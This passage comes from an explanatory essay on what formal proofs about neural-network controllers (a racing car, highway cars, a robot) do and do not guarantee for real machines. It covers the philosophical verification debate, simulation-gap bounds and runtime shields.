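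The value of b depends on the controller. In the uncovered hallway, controllers with a proof ranged from no safe runs in ten to nine in ten. Optimizing a policy further in the model may also lower b, as perhaps happened with the residual policies that crashed the quadrotor. If b fell from 0.6 to 0.4, the overall figure would drop from 0.96 to 0.94, even though the proof was still perfect.

The risk over many runs also depends on whether the model's adequacy changes from run to run. If it does, and each run independently has a 96% chance of being safe, a machine has about a 66% chance of getting through ten runs safely. If adequacy is fixed for each machine, the chance is about 90%, because nine machines in ten never fail and the tenth, which fails in about 40% of its runs, almost always fails within ten. For a fleet of 1,000 identical cars on identical roads, the expected number of failures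 per run is 40 in both cases. But if adequacy is fixed and the same for every car, each run will probably produce either no failures or about 400.

A flaw that stays the same from run to run is easier to find. With the numbers above, ten hardware runs without a failure would raise the probability of adequacy from 0.9 to more than 0.999. Real tests give less reassurance, because a flaw may appear only when the battery runs down, on a different floor or after a repair. OpenAI's robot hand did much worse with the same policy a year later.

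The chance that all five unproved premises hold depends on whether they fail together or separately. If each holds with probability 0.95, all five hold 77% of the time when failures are independent and 95% of the time when the premises fail only together. One fault can break more than one premise, as when a late sensor reading makes the timing wrong and also carries the machine out of its verified region.

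### The dispute about what verification means

Philosophers and computer scientists debated what a proof about a model shows about the real machine long before anyone verified a neural controller. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) discusses a 1960 incident in which an American warning system mistook the rising moon for a massive missile attack. Smith argues that proving the system correct would not have prevented the false alarm, because a proof of correctness compares a program with a specification. The specification is itself a model of the world, and in this case the model left out the moon.

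The racing car's crashes closely match this example. The proof about its controllers was correct, but it was about a hallway in which a reading of 5 m always meant open space, just as the warning system had no way to interpret an echo from the moon. Ladkin (1996) takes up Smith's question in *Limiting Program Verification* and adds that the causes of recorded computer failures range from carelessness to subtle effects that people discovered only through experience. The reflections were probably one of these subtle effects, at least for a team modelling the scanner for the first time.

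Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, accepts that mathematicians can prove things about algorithms, because algorithms are logical structures. But he argues that a running program is a physical process, and deduction alone cannot guarantee what a physical process will do. He concludes that a completely reliable and general method of guaranteeing a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

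*Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the same journal from defenders of the field, called Fetzer's article a distortion and denied that anyone verifies programs to get an absolute guarantee. In a later online exchange, Fetzer wrote that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics. The two sides were closer than their tone suggests. Neither believed that a proof settles how a physical computer will behave, and much of the quarrel was about whether the word "verified" suggests that it does.

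The backdoored classifiers of Szász and colleagues support Fetzer's distinction, since the mathematical network and the running one gave opposite results. But the cruise-control work shows that one can prove a bound on the gap between the two, given assumptions about the chip. For small controllers, Fetzer's argument is correct but usually a minor concern in practice.

Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz extended the scepticism to numerical models in a 1994 *Science* article about the earth sciences. They argued that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, because such systems are never closed and scientists never know all the inputs. Different models can also fit the same observations equally well. Agreement with data can therefore support a model but cannot show that it is true.

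The second point is more serious for controllers, because models that agree without feedback can differ in a closed loop, as in JuliaControl's example. The first point matters less for a laboratory machine than for an aquifer, because engineers can run the machine hundreds of times and can change its surroundings to fit the model, as Ivanov and colleagues did in the hallway.

Defenders of proofs claim that a proof, though not a guarantee, removes one class of error, makes assumptions explicit and identifies what engineers should measure.

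The highway networks are good evidence for the first claim. The second network had seemed safe after a thousand runs without a crash, but an attempt to prove it safe turned up thousands of ways for it to crash. The racing car is weaker evidence, because in the covered hallway the two controllers without a proof were safe about as often as the ten with one. A proof is presumably most useful when failures are rare enough that testing would miss them.

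The claim about explicit assumptions is only partly right, because a formula shows the effects that the modeller included but not the ones left out. Ivanov and colleagues could check the missing slip angle because they had left it out knowingly. The scanner's equation, d/cos φ, was just as explicit, but it has no term for mirrors or polished surfaces. To find such an omission, somebody has to think of it or watch the machine fail.

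Proofs are most useful for identifying what to measure. For the highway car, those quantities are the longest reaction time, the weakest braking the car can count on and the strongest braking of the car ahead. An engineer could check all three in a day on a test track. The hallway proof, however, gave no reason to measure which surfaces reflected the laser, because the model had no variable for reflection.

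The same disagreement has returned in the debate about "guaranteed safe AI", an approach that David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024. It combines a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, with a safety specification and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is relative to the world model. Critics such as Andrew Dickson replied that proofs about rough approximations of the physical world are the most anyone can expect.

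The evidence from the controllers supports the critics' view that the world model is the weak point. Surprises occurred even with a car that only steers, in a hallway 1.5 m wide. But the evidence also suggests that a world model doesn't have to be accurate everywhere, as long as it allows for enough bad outcomes. The robust safety filter did this by including a worst-case push from the wind. It is much harder to know whether anyone could write down such worst cases for an AI system that deals with people and institutions, and laboratory machines offer little evidence about that.

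### Attaching evidence to the model

Researchers have tried to support the premise that the model covers the real machine's behavior by measuring the gap between model and machine, proving safety for a wider set of disturbances, or checking the model's assumptions while the machine runs.

Sangeerth and Jagtap developed a form of the first approach that they call a simulation-gap function. Write f(x, u) for the next state that the simple equations predict from state x and command u. The gap function γ(x, u) is a bound on how far the detailed simulator's next state can be from this prediction, and it varies with the state and the command. A controller designed for the simple equations then has to work for every next state within

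f(x, u) ± γ(x, u)

The gap between the model and the machine is a bounded disturbance whose size depends on the machine's state. The 2022 hardware study of measured gaps used a single bound for the whole machine. Such a bound has to be large enough for the worst state, and it applies in every state.

To find γ, they sampled states and commands on a fine grid and ran both models from each point. They trained a neural network whose output is at least as large as the observed difference at every grid point. For states between the grid points, they added a margin that depends on how steeply the network's output and the true difference can change.

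The tests used a pendulum and a wheeled robot that can move in any direction. A controller designed from the robot's simple equations drove it into an obstacle in the detailed simulator. When the design included the gap function, the robot reached its target. The pendulum stayed within its limits in the simulator only when the design included the gap function.

The guarantee is less solid than the demonstrations. The steepness of the true gap has to be estimated from a finite number of samples, so the bound holds only if that estimate holds. The margin is also large. With the published constants for the robot, it is about 20 cm per step, on top of a learned gap of up to 11 cm, while the robot can drive at most 30 cm along each axis in a step. A controller that allowed for a disturbance that large could hardly guarantee reaching any target. The paper omits the details of the controller design,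 so it is unclear how the controller handled such disturbances.

The bound also does not extend to the real machine. Sangeerth and Jagtap leave that extension to future work. A gap measured on hardware would be better evidence, but it would still cover only the conditions in which it was measured. Someone who measured the racing car's scanner only in the covered hallway would have found a small gap and been wrongly confident about the other hallway.

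The drawback of widening the disturbance set is easier to state in advance. In the braking-car example, the car had to drive about a fifth slower to allow for a dusty floor and a delay. By the illustrative calculation, widening the set is worthwhile if it noticeably raises adequacy and the verification tool can still finish the proof.

Monitors that check the machine while it runs can catch problems that nobody predicted. Prebet and colleagues derived two from their highway proof. One replaces any command that breaks the envelope with a safe fallback. The other, called a shield, picks the command that the network ranks highest among those the envelope allows. In tests from 1,000 starting states, their first network drove a car with weak brakes behind one that braked hard. The network alone crashed in 99.6% of runs. With either monitor it never crashed, and its average reward rose from 5.44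 to 16.47.

These monitors check the network's commands against the model. A separate test checks the model itself by determining whether each observed change in the car's state is possible under the model's equations. The shield normally works only while this test passes. In the highway simulator, the test failed so often that it would have switched the shield off in most states. The group therefore relaxed it to check only whether the car was still in the region from which the envelope can keep it safe, and also had to widen that region's speed limits.

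The alarms were correct, since the simulator did differ from the model. Relaxing the test made the shield usable but removed most of the evidence about whether its guarantee applied. There were no crashes in simulation, but the same decision on a road would mean relying on the envelope while a monitor indicated that the car was not behaving like the model the envelope was based on.

An alarm also has to come early enough to act on. A scanner monitor could detect that one ray reads 5 m while its neighbours read 0.8 m and slow the car before the network steers towards the gap, although a real corner can produce a similar jump. But low friction on a dusty floor shows up only when the car brakes, and by then the car may be too close to the obstacle to stop.
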